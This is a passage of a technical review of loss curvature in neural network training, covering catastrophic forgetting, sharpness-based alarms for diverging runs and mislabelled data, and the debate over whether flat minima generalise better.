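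Some of the rise may come from longer training itself. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained separate 60-million-weight models on 12 to 192 billion tokens. Models trained on more tokens had higher curvature along the direction in which later fine-tuning moved them. Each model was trained with a full cosine schedule, so the final learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

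The OLMo-2 readings support a rising trend, but not a precise comparison with 2/η, so they can't show how close the original run was to its limit. Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than the originals, which changes the threshold. They also lacked the original optimiser's internal state, so they rebuilt it over 100 steps with the weights frozen, then averaged the next 100 readings.

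### Measuring one loss along another's update

Fine-tuning a model on new data can raise its loss on the old data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Relative critical sharpness applies the same search to two losses. It equals 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which a step in the update direction from one loss, L₂, raises the other loss, L₁.

Suppose L₁ is the valley loss at (0.01, 1), where both slopes are 1. If L₂ gives the update (0, 1), the relative critical sharpness is 1, so L₁ does not rise at any learning rate up to 2. The update (1, 0) gives a relative critical sharpness of 100, which lowers that limit to 0.02. The update (1, −1) goes downhill along x and equally uphill along y, so the slopes cancel and the curvature makes even the smallest step raise L₁.

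Kalra and colleagues used this to choose a training mix for the pre-trained OLMo-2 model. They computed updates from mixtures of DCLM and mathematics text and, without applying them, measured how each would change the loss on several tasks. When the mix was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for DCLM than for the other tasks. When it was almost pure DCLM, relative critical sharpness rose for mathematics and for two benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level arithmetic problems) and MMLU (a general-knowledge exam). The curves crossed at about 70% DCLM, the mix that allows the largest learning rate before any task's loss rises.

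They then trained the model on a billion tokens with various mixes and learning rates. GSM8K accuracy was usually highest with little DCLM and a high learning rate, beyond the point where the pre-training loss starts to rise. MMLU accuracy held up best below that point. They judged that the best compromise was about 60% DCLM with a learning rate of 0.00003.

The agreement between 70% and 60% is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one pair of benchmarks. The best compromise also depends on how much a developer values each score, which the measurement can't determine. A developer who wanted only arithmetic would do better to ignore the limit. On the full mid-training mix, the curves crossed at about 60% DCLM, compared with the 47% that OLMo-2's developers used, but Kalra and colleagues did not train a model to test that prediction.

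### Adding noise to the weights

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) used a simpler proxy in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to every weight and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after. They averaged this over 4,000 samples from the Pile, with ten draws of noise for each batch.

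For noise this small, the divergence is about ½dᵀFd, where d is the noise and F is the Fisher matrix. Averaged over draws, it is ½σ² times the trace of F, where σ is the standard deviation. The proxy therefore estimates total curvature, not the largest eigenvalue, and could rise without the largest eigenvalue rising if many small eigenvalues grew together. Rofin and colleagues compared the proxy with true sharpness only on checkpoints of Pythia-14m, which has 14 million weights, and found that they tracked each other closely. Most of the models they then studied have 1 to 3 billion weights, roughly 70 to 210 times as many.

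In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart, so rounding would remove most of this noise unless the program stores the weights in 32 bits.

Longer pre-training can improve a model yet leave it worse after fine-tuning, an effect that Jacob Springer and co-authors described in 2025 as catastrophic overtraining. Rofin and colleagues proposed that this happens because decaying the learning rate raises sharpness, which makes fine-tuning more destructive. Their sharpness proxy rose during pre-training in all five models they measured. In two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, it stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and climbed steeply once the rate began to fall. From that point, fine-tuning SmolLM3 also caused a greater loss of general ability.

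A direct test did not confirm this. Rofin and colleagues resumed SmolLM3's pre-training for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with the rate decaying to zero over the second half. The proxy followed similar curves in both runs and even seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to different training data disturbed it, and they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

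Watts and colleagues offer stronger evidence of a causal link, though in models about 50 times smaller. They deliberately varied the pre-training schedule and found that higher peak learning rates gave both lower curvature along the fine-tuning update and less forgetting. Shorter decay periods also reduced forgetting, which was lowest with the shortest decay they tried, 5% of the run. A decay of 20% gave the lowest pre-training loss.

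They also tested whether curvature could predict how much a model forgets. If fine-tuning moves the weights by D, the second-order estimate of the rise in pre-training loss is ½DᵀHD. For models fine-tuned on code, this estimate was usually too high. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates, but the error grew at higher rates and in models pre-trained for longer.

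## Can curvature monitoring catch a training run that is going wrong?

Curvature measurements can reveal an unstable training run, but high or rising curvature is often normal, and simpler measurements detect many other faults just as well. Researchers have tested curvature monitoring on three main kinds of fault: learning rates that are too high, mistakes in the data or network design, and wrong labels in the training set.

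### Sharpness before a run diverges

A run diverges when its loss grows until the computer can no longer represent it. In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of image classifiers and six-layer transformers trained with SGD and momentum. In successful runs, the sharpness eventually stayed below 2/η or fluctuated just above it. In runs that diverged, the last reading before the failure was above 2/η.

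A reading above 2/η is still an unreliable warning on its own. Some networks started above the limit, became briefly unstable and then trained normally, and healthy runs at the edge of stability stay close to it for long periods. Networks that started further above the limit were more likely to diverge, but Gilmer and colleagues did not calculate how often an alarm set at any given level would have correctly predicted divergence.

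Low sharpness at the start doesn't guarantee stability either. Two kinds of transformer and an image network began below the limit and still diverged, because their sharpness rose rapidly in the first steps. The image network was initialised with MetaInit, a method designed to lower the initial curvature, and diverged before step 100. Another image network, trained without normalisation layers at a learning rate of 0.1, diverged within three steps. Measuring sharpness every 100 steps would not have caught either image network's failure in time.

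Gilmer and colleagues prevented the three-step failure with learning-rate warm-up, raising the rate from zero to 0.1 over 1,000 steps. The sharpness limit was 200 at step 100, when the learning rate was 0.01, and fell to 20 by step 1,000. As the limit fell, the weights moved to flatter regions, and the measured sharpness fell with it for much of the warm-up. But transformers trained to translate diverged even with warm-ups of 400 and 4,000 steps.

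A learning-rate search can reveal a curvature problem without any Hessian-vector products. Gilmer and colleagues trained three versions of an image network at many learning rates and batch sizes. In the version with low curvature, the best learning rate rose almost in proportion to the batch size, and larger batches cut the number of steps accordingly. In the version with high curvature, the best learning rate stayed near 0.003, which was almost always the largest rate at which training did not diverge, and larger batches hardly helped. They suggest treating this second pattern as a sign that curvature is limiting training speed.

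### Tracking sharpness in transformers with billions of weights

*Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) adapted power iteration to track sharpness during training at this scale. The method starts from the eigenvector found at the previous step instead of a random vector. In a four-layer transformer small enough to compute the exact Hessian, the top eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per step. Five Hessian-vector products starting from the saved eigenvector gave a more accurate sharpness estimate than 20 starting from a random vector.

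Even five products per step make each step take about 11 times as long, if each product takes as long as two gradients on the full training batch. Computing the products on a smaller batch or less often would reduce this, but measuring less often leaves the saved eigenvector further out of date.

Starting each estimate from the previous eigenvector can also delay a warning. Suppose the sharpest direction has curvature 100, and the curvature in another direction suddenly rises to 120. If the saved vector's component along the new direction is only 1% of its component along the old one, an estimate that uses five matrix-vector products per training step is still about 100 after the first step. It reaches about 110 after five steps and 120 after eight. A run that diverges within three steps would fail before the estimate rose noticeably.

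Ramasinghe and colleagues trained transformers with 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on web text, using AdamW and a peak learning rate of 0.008. The smallest model, with 8 layers, trained smoothly. In the 16-layer and 32-layer models, both the sharpness and the preconditioned sharpness spiked during the learning-rate warm-up, and the runs diverged. The peak rate was 20 times the 0.0004 that they describe as common for models of this type, so the experiment shows how a run fails when the learning rate is deliberately set too high. Curvature and loss spiked together, but the experiment does not show how many steps before a loss spike the curvature would give warning.

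Adam partly counteracts such spikes because gradients usually grow when curvature surges, which raises Adam's divisors and lowers the preconditioned sharpness. But the divisors average squared gradients over roughly 1,000 steps at the usual setting, so a sudden spike can pass the limit before they adjust. They also scale each weight's update separately, so they cannot quickly suppress a steep direction that combines many weights.

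*Taming Curvature* proposes architecture warm-up as a remedy. Half of the layers start with their weights at zero, so they pass their input through unchanged. They stay frozen until the learning rate peaks, then start training in four groups, 500 steps apart. On a 16-layer model at the high learning rate, architecture warm-up was the only one of five methods that finished training on all three data sets. In a longer run on 25 billion tokens, it reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 18.35, compared with 20.28 for the best alternative, which normalises the vectors used in attention.

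The method's description leaves unclear how the layers begin to learn. Each layer multiplies its input by one weight matrix and the result by another, and the gradient of each matrix is zero when the other matrix is zero. If both start at exactly zero, the layer never learns. Starting one matrix at small random values would solve this, so the code may differ from the description. If the code matches the description, the stability could come simply from training a network with half as many active layers.

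### Rising curvature in a healthy run

An alarm that goes off whenever sharpness is high can flag a successful training run and miss a failed one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, studied networks that learn to solve physical equations. On one equation, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose most steeply while the training loss was falling fastest, and both then levelled off. On harder equations, some networks got stuck at a high loss in regions where the Hessian eigenvalues were small.

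Most of these networks used L-BFGS, an optimiser that searches for a suitable size for each step, so the limit 2/η does not apply to them directly. The largest eigenvalues could exceed 1,000 or even 10,000, compared with about 10 in an image classifier that Wang and colleagues also trained. A threshold set for one kind of model therefore can't be reused for another.

### Mistakes in the data or the network

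The *Cockpit* paper presents four cases in which the loss alone did not explain what was happening. Only one of them needed a Hessian eigenvalue:

| Case | What revealed it | Hessian needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 | Histogram of gradient entries | No |
| Many gradients close to zero in some layers | Separate histogram for each layer | No |
| Learning rate too high or too low | Alpha | No |
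| Early plateau that looked like a failed start | Sharpness | Yes |

Images whose pixel values were left at 0 to 255 instead of scaled to 0 to 1 are easy to overlook, because common plotting software adjusts the brightness automatically and makes them look the same as scaled images. Schneider and colleagues gave the gradient histogram a default range of about −1 to 1, which makes oversized gradients obvious. A sharpness reading would probably reveal the mistake too, but it takes far more computation than the histogram. With one weight w, input x and loss ½(wx − y)², the curvature is x², so inputs 255 times as large multiply it by 65,025.

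In the second case, Schneider and colleagues compared two networks that were identical except that one used ReLU and the other used sigmoid units, whose output barely changes when the input is very positive or very negative. The histograms for the whole networks looked similar because the layers near the output have most of the weights. In the histograms for individual layers, many gradients in several layers of the sigmoid network were practically zero.

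On four test problems, all the good runs had a median alpha above zero, which means that their steps typically went past the valley floor. Extreme overshooting gave poor results. An engineer can use alpha to compare runs of the same network, but the best value varied between problems.

In the first 100 steps of training an image network on CIFAR-100, the loss, the gradient norm and the distance from the starting weights hardly changed, so the run looked stuck. But the sharpness was falling steadily, and after step 100 the network began to learn. Monitoring the sharpness would have kept an engineer from stopping a healthy run, although waiting another 100 steps would have done the same. Schneider and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their tool, and they suggest a larger user study to gather more evidence that it helps engineers.

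### A trace for every layer

A large network can memorise wrong labels, which lowers its training loss but usually harms its accuracy on new data. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh built a warning signal for this memorisation from the Hessian trace of each layer. They estimated each trace with Hutchinson's method, which uses one Hessian-vector product per probe.

One product per probe is enough to estimate the curvature of every layer. The example Hessian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows why, if each of its two weights is a separate layer. The probe (1, 1) gives the product (3, 3), and multiplying each entry by the matching probe entry gives an estimate of 3 for each layer. The probe (1, −1) gives the product (1, −1), so both estimates are 1. Averaging over the two probes gives the correct value of 2 for each layer, because the curvature between the layers added 1 to the first estimates and subtracted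 1 from the second. For a network with 20 layers, this method needs a twentieth as many products as measuring each layer separately.

Curvature between layers still adds noise to the estimates. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh's variance formula covers only the entries within a layer, so it predicts no noise in this example, but the estimates vary between 1 and 3. Networks with strong interactions between layers may therefore need more than the five to ten probes Bolshim and Kugaevskikh recommend.

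When a layer uses a weight more than once, the program must differentiate with respect to the shared weight itself. Treating each use as a separate weight made the trace too small in the earlier network with output w², but it can also make the trace too large. Suppose a layer applies one weight w to the inputs 1 and −0.5 and adds the results. The output is 0.5w, and its curvature under the square loss is 0.25. Treating the two uses as separate weights gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, five times the correct value.

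### How the alarm works

The trace changes during every normal run, so the alarm compares each reading with readings from clean runs at the same step:

1. Train 20 networks on correct labels. At each measurement step, compute the mean and standard deviation of their traces.
2. In the run being monitored, express each reading as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the clean mean.
3. Keep a running total for high readings. At each measurement, add z − 0.5, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
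4. Keep a second total for low readings by adding −z − 0.5 in the same way.
5. Raise an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold h.

This is a cumulative-sum rule, which factories use to detect small but lasting changes in a production process. With h = 7.33, the value for one network and data set, readings that stay two standard deviations too high add 1.5 each and trigger the alarm at the fifth reading. A single reading five standard deviations too high adds only 4.5, and nine normal readings then bring the total back to zero.

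Bolshim and Kugaevskikh set h so that clean runs would average 1,000 measurements between false alarms. Each run had about 117 measurements, so they expected false alarms in about 11% of clean runs.

### What the 179 detections support

The alarm was tested on three image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 25%, 40% or 60% wrong labels in the training set. It went off in 179 of the 180 runs with wrong labels, missing one with 25%. It also went off in 16 of 120 clean runs (13%).

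The alarm may be detecting wrong labels before the network memorises them. With 40% or 60% wrong labels, it usually went off within the first three epochs. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh note that networks with 60% wrong labels do not consistently start to memorise, yet the alarm went off in all 60 of those runs.

Uncertain predictions are a likely cause of higher curvature when many labels are wrong. If 40% of labels are wrong, a network that has learned the true classes should give the correct class a probability of about 0.6. With only two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs would then be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For a network trained on clean labels that is 99% sure of its predictions, it would be 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, about 1/24 as much.

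If so, the training loss should show the same difference with almost no extra computation. Suppose the 40% of wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes of CIFAR-10. A network that has not memorised them can't reach an average loss below 1.55, while one trained on clean labels can approach zero. A cumulative-sum alarm on the loss, calibrated with the same clean runs, might work just as well. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh left comparisons with validation loss (the loss on held-out data) and the gradient norm for later work.

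The need for clean runs is a bigger practical problem. An engineer who has 20 runs with labels known to be correct already has clean data and can train on that instead. The baseline also applies only to one combination of network, data and training schedule. Deliberately changing the learning rate also changes the curvature, so it could trigger a false alarm. For a large language model, 20 reference runs would cost far more than the run being monitored.

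Bolshim and Kugaevskikh estimate that ten probes every 100 steps add at most 10% to training time for networks with up to 50 million weights. This assumes that each probe's Hessian-vector product takes no longer than a gradient. If it takes twice as long, the probes add at most 20%.

They refer readers to a companion preprint, *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (Bolshim and Kugaevskikh, 2026), for tests with other alarm settings. Its corrected version reports six experiments in the main text, none with wrong labels, and cautions that changes in the curvature measures it proposes are not established signs that training has entered a new phase.

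### How many alarms would be true

Half of the test runs or more had a fault, but in practice most runs are probably sound. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs have wrong labels, and that the alarm performs as it did in the tests:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,320 | 8,580 | 9,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,419 alarms, or 7%, are true. If 10% of runs had wrong labels, 45% of the alarms would be true. The test had only 120 clean runs, so the real false-alarm rate could plausibly lie between 8% and 21%. If 1% of runs had wrong labels, the share of true alarms could then be between 5% and 11%.

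An alarm would still raise the chance of a fault from 1% to 7%, which could justify checking a sample of the labels but not stopping the run. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, since only about one in 8,600 runs without an alarm would have wrong labels if the detection rate held up.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% per run without any loss of detections. That is an average of one false alarm per 11,600 measurements or so, instead of one per 1,000. The 20 clean runs provide only about 2,340 measurements, too few to set such a threshold reliably.

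### Cheaper signals and use in large runs

Gradients from a network's last layer may be enough to detect wrong labels. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) computed these gradients for each training example and measured how many directions they spread over. Their measure, the effective rank, is 4 if the gradients spread equally over four directions, and about 1.2 if one direction has 97% of the spread and three others have 1% each. The matrix they used is the last layer's empirical Fisher, except that it is scaled differently and the average gradient is subtracted, so the method needs no Hessian-vector products.

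The effective rank rose while networks memorised wrong labels and fell once they had fitted those labels. Its peak averaged 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% wrong labels. In several settings the rank began to rise before accuracy on test data fell, but Bathula and Joshi identified the start of the rise only after the runs had finished and did not test it as a warning during training.

The method can also identify mislabelled examples. Bathula and Joshi removed each example in turn and recorded how much the effective rank changed. Among the 100 examples that raised it most, 69% to 96% had wrong labels in the tests with artificial errors, and 94% did on a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling mistakes. An engineer could check those examples directly, whereas a layer's trace doesn't show which labels are wrong.

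Validation loss already catches some faults in fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that runs with a constant learning rate of 0.003 often reached a reasonable validation loss and then got worse late in training. The paper also monitors the Hessian trace, which it estimates from squared gradient norms. If those gradients use the labels in the data, the result is the trace of the empirical Fisher rather than the Hessian, so the estimate would be least reliable when memorisation is the fault.

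Curvature monitoring does not appear to be routine in large training runs. Ramasinghe and colleagues write that methods for controlling curvature are "not popular" in large-scale transformer training because curvature is hard to estimate. The automatic monitor for K2-Horizon, for example, tracked only the training loss. Its engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint after each of 40 failures. Measuring curvature at checkpoints saved shortly before those failures, and at 40 checkpoints from stable stretches, would test whether curvature gives an earlier warning than the loss or the gradient norm.

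## Does low curvature mean that a model will generalise?

Low curvature does not reliably mean that a model will generalise. Networks at flat minima, where the loss stays low over a wide range of weights, often do better on new data than networks at sharp ones. But the relationship depends on how researchers measure flatness and train the networks, and in some large comparisons the flatter networks do worse.

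### The case for flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights in which the error stays nearly constant. They argued that the weights in such a region take fewer bits to record. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If it can move by 0.25 either way with little effect on the network's outputs, it takes about two bits to record. If it can move by only 0.001, it takes about ten. By the minimum-description-length principle, which favours the shortest adequate description of the data, the network that needs fewer bits should generalise better.

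One training method penalises the need for precise weights. It was tested on 200 noisy data points, on a task where no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks had errors 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that minimum, while ten networks trained with the penalty were at most 0.25 points above it. The penalty also switched off every hidden unit except the one the task needs, so the test cannot separate the benefit of flatness from that of a smaller network.

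Interest in flatness revived when Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used it to explain why large batches often give worse test accuracy. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training data. The large-batch versions were 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points less accurate on test data. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around each solution for the largest rise in the loss, which was about 9 to 220 times greater for the large-batch solutions. They suggested that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of narrow valleys, so that training can settle only in wide ones.

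In their own follow-up tests, data augmentation and two other remedies narrowed the accuracy gap, but the solutions remained relatively sharp, which complicates this explanation. The number of updates also differed, since one pass through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 but only ten with batches of 5,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites later work that attributed the gap to too few updates and removed it completely by adjusting their number.

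The most practical support comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move a short distance ρ uphill along it.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
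4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary step with the second gradient.

On a quadratic loss, the largest rise within distance ρ of a minimum is ½ρ² times the sharpness. With ρ = 0.1, the largest rise is 0.5 when the sharpness is 100 and 0.005 when the sharpness is 1. Foret and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) improved generalisation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several fine-tuning tasks. It also made networks about as robust to wrong labels as methods designed for that purpose did. SAM roughly doubles the computation because it requires two gradients per step.

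### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that many different weights can compute the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the curvature but leaves every output the same.

The earlier network with two one-weight layers shows how much. Its loss is

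L = ½(ab − 1)²,

and every point with ab = 1 is a minimum. The Hessian there has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), with eigenvalues 0 and a² + b².

| Weights (a, b) | Output for input 1 | Sharpness | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 0.02 |

Both networks give the same output for every positive input, so they generalise equally well, but one is 50 times sharper. Increasing *a* further can make the sharpness arbitrarily high. The trace has the same problem, because here it equals the sharpness.

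Measuring the size of the low-loss region instead of its curvature does not help. For small ε, the weights with loss below ε form a strip along the curve ab = 1, and at large a the strip is about 2√(2ε)/a wide. Its area from a = 1 to a = A is therefore about 2√(2ε) ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region has infinite volume at every non-trivial minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

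Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, note that ordinary training would probably never reach such lopsided weights. In the example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 cannot settle at (10, 0.1). So the objection shows that a sharp minimum can generalise, but it leaves open whether sharpness is a useful guide to the networks that training produces.

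### Can a flat minimum generalise badly?

In the two-weight network, rescaling cannot make a minimum arbitrarily flat, because a² + b² is at least 2 when ab = 1. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) uses this limit to argue that the rescaling objection does not settle whether flat solutions can generalise badly. It then proves that they can under the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes.

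The curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as a network's predictions become more confident, so a network that has fitted every label with great confidence, including the wrong labels, can sit in a nearly flat region. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to such solutions, especially when there were many examples. Flatness could also guarantee good generalisation within some regions of the data.

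Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three situations among two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and so do the solutions found by methods that minimise sharpness. In the third, some of the flattest solutions also generalise badly, but the sharpness-minimising methods still find good ones. Something other than flatness must therefore explain SAM's success in at least some cases, which makes that success weak evidence that flat minima generalise better. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalise badly even in stochastic convex optimisation, a much simpler setting than neural networks.

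Theorists can still prove generalisation guarantees for flat minima in particular settings. However, *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out that a guarantee covering every minimum with a Hessian trace below some threshold becomes vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out, once the threshold is large enough.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

Researchers responded to Dinh and colleagues by measuring flatness relative to the size of the weights. Adaptive sharpness, which Jungmin Kwon and co-authors introduced in 2021, allows large weights to move further than small ones. For small movements around a minimum, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the entry for each pair of weights i and j has been multiplied by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. This changes the entries at (10, 0.1) from 0.01, 1, 1 and 100 to all 1s, which is what they already are at (1, 1), so both minima have an adaptive sharpness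 of 2.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the model's confidence. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its last layer by a large number pushes the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any predicted class. A common remedy is to rescale the network's outputs to a standard size before measuring sharpness.

Another measure, relative flatness, treats the network as a feature extractor followed by a final model. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites a study of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. In that study, relative flatness consistently predicted when generalisation would begin. Networks that the researchers regularised away from flat solutions generalised much later, which suggests that flatness was a cause of generalisation.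 This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, but grokking is an unusual form of training.

### What large comparisons found

The strongest early evidence that sharpness predicts generalisation came from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues' *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained 2,187 image networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings, such as learning rate, batch size and depth. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, because differences in training loss could otherwise predict generalisation by themselves. Repeat runs and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

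Jiang and colleagues tested how well 40 measures ranked pairs of networks by generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair correctly, −1 if it ranks every pair in reverse and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Measures based on sharpness did best overall. One of them, which measures how far the weights can move relative to their size before training error passes 10%, scored 0.484, so it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. The number of weights scored −0.175.

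The scores behind this average vary widely. The same measure scored 0.762 among networks that differed only in learning rate, but 0.148 among those that differed only in dropout. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from this work, looking for failures in particular conditions instead of averaging over them. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation.

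None of these measures was a Hessian eigenvalue. Kaur and colleagues studied the largest eigenvalue directly and tried to change it without changing test accuracy, or the reverse:

| Change to training | Sharpness | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Improves |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Stops improving beyond some point |
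| Higher learning rate and batch size, in the same proportion | Falls | About the same |
| Stronger SAM, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Does not improve, and sometimes worsens |
| Very high dropout | Falls | Worsens |
| Adding batch normalisation | About the same | Improves at high learning rates, worsens at low ones |

For most of these tests, Kaur and colleagues trained an 11-layer image network on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy. Small-batch and large-batch runs sometimes reached similar sharpness, but the small-batch runs were much more accurate on test data. SAM failed at large batches in some tests, but it helped at both batch sizes in a network with batch normalisation. Kaur and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other measures of flatness, such as the trace.

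Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, then tested adaptive sharpness on larger networks, including transformers. A positive correlation in their results means that flatter networks had lower test error:

| Networks | Correlation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Close to zero or negative |
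| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, mostly fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on altered or unusual images |
| 50 versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned with different random seeds | At most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they rescaled the outputs |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.68 without rescaling the outputs |

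On one test of unusual sentences, error ranged from 45% to 95% across the 50 BERT networks, yet sharpness hardly distinguished good networks from bad. The CIFAR-10 experiments included only networks with a training error of 1% or less, so incomplete training does not explain why sharpness failed to predict generalisation there. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had lower test error, but this correlation did not hold across networks with different augmentation.

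Recent studies have not settled whether low curvature predicts generalisation. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a formula that closely tracks the largest eigenvalue and applies it to about 350 points where training could stop. About 90% of them had low values, and the paper links the sharper outliers to worse test performance. This supports avoiding extremely sharp solutions, but it does not show that sharpness can predict which of the ordinary ones will generalise better.

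*The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) tested sharpness as a way to choose between checkpoints from the same run. In one test, the checkpoint whose largest Hessian eigenvalue was smallest had 55.4% accuracy on a related data set, while a checkpoint from 700 epochs earlier, chosen by an alternative criterion, had 56.9%. In another test, the figures were 56.4% and 56.8%. With held-out data, an engineer can compare checkpoints directly using forward passes, which takes less computation than either criterion.

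### How the learning rate creates a correlation

Full-batch gradient descent tends to hold sharpness near 2/η, so a higher learning rate usually gives a flatter network. If higher rates happen to improve test accuracy, the flattest network will be the most accurate, even if flatness contributes nothing to accuracy. If higher rates reduce accuracy instead, flat networks will appear to generalise badly, even though the sharpness readings are the same.

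Higher learning rates often help when engineers train image networks from scratch with small batches, but in fine-tuning they can destroy useful features that the model has already learned. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that CLIP models fine-tuned at higher learning rates were flatter but made more errors on altered or unusual images. Adaptive sharpness, which corrects for the size of the weights, also fell as the learning rate rose in their CIFAR-10 networks, so this correction does not remove the confounding effect of the learning rate.

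Varying other settings may not remove this problem either. Batch size, momentum and weight decay all affect the amount of noise in training, which is closely tied to the benefit of high learning rates. A study that varies all of them may largely be measuring the effect of noise several times. A fairer test would hold these settings fixed, or change sharpness and accuracy independently as Kaur and colleagues did.

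Even without this confound, no single definition of sharpness suits every data set. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this with a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. In this model, adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values if it is defined as the average rise in the loss, and the largest absolute value if it is defined as the worst-case rise. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) score 1 on both measures, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) score 2 on the average measure and 0.5 on the worst-case one. The first solution is therefore flatter by the average measure, and the second by the worst-case measure. The average measure is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure if all of them do, so choosing correctly requires knowing in advance roughly how many inputs matter.

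### When the second derivative is zero

Hessian eigenvalues can also misdescribe how flat a minimum is. Consider losses with one weight and a minimum at w = 0, and measure the width of the region where the loss is below a tolerance ε:

| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Width at ε = 0.00000001 | How the width shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100w² | 200 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | ε^½ |
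| w² | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | ε^½ |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | ε^¼ |
| 0 | 0 | No limit | No limit | Does not shrink |

The loss w⁴ has a minimum at w = 0, but its second derivative there is zero, the same as for a constant loss. Minima where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue are called degenerate, and they are normal in neural networks, where most eigenvalues are close to zero. The Hessian does not show whether the loss rises slowly in the directions with zero eigenvalues, as w⁴ does, or stays constant.

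The local learning coefficient is the exponent in the last column, ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. With many weights, it describes how the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks with the tolerance. An ordinary quadratic minimum with n weights has a coefficient of n/2, since each weight contributes ½, and degenerate minima have lower coefficients. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate minima.

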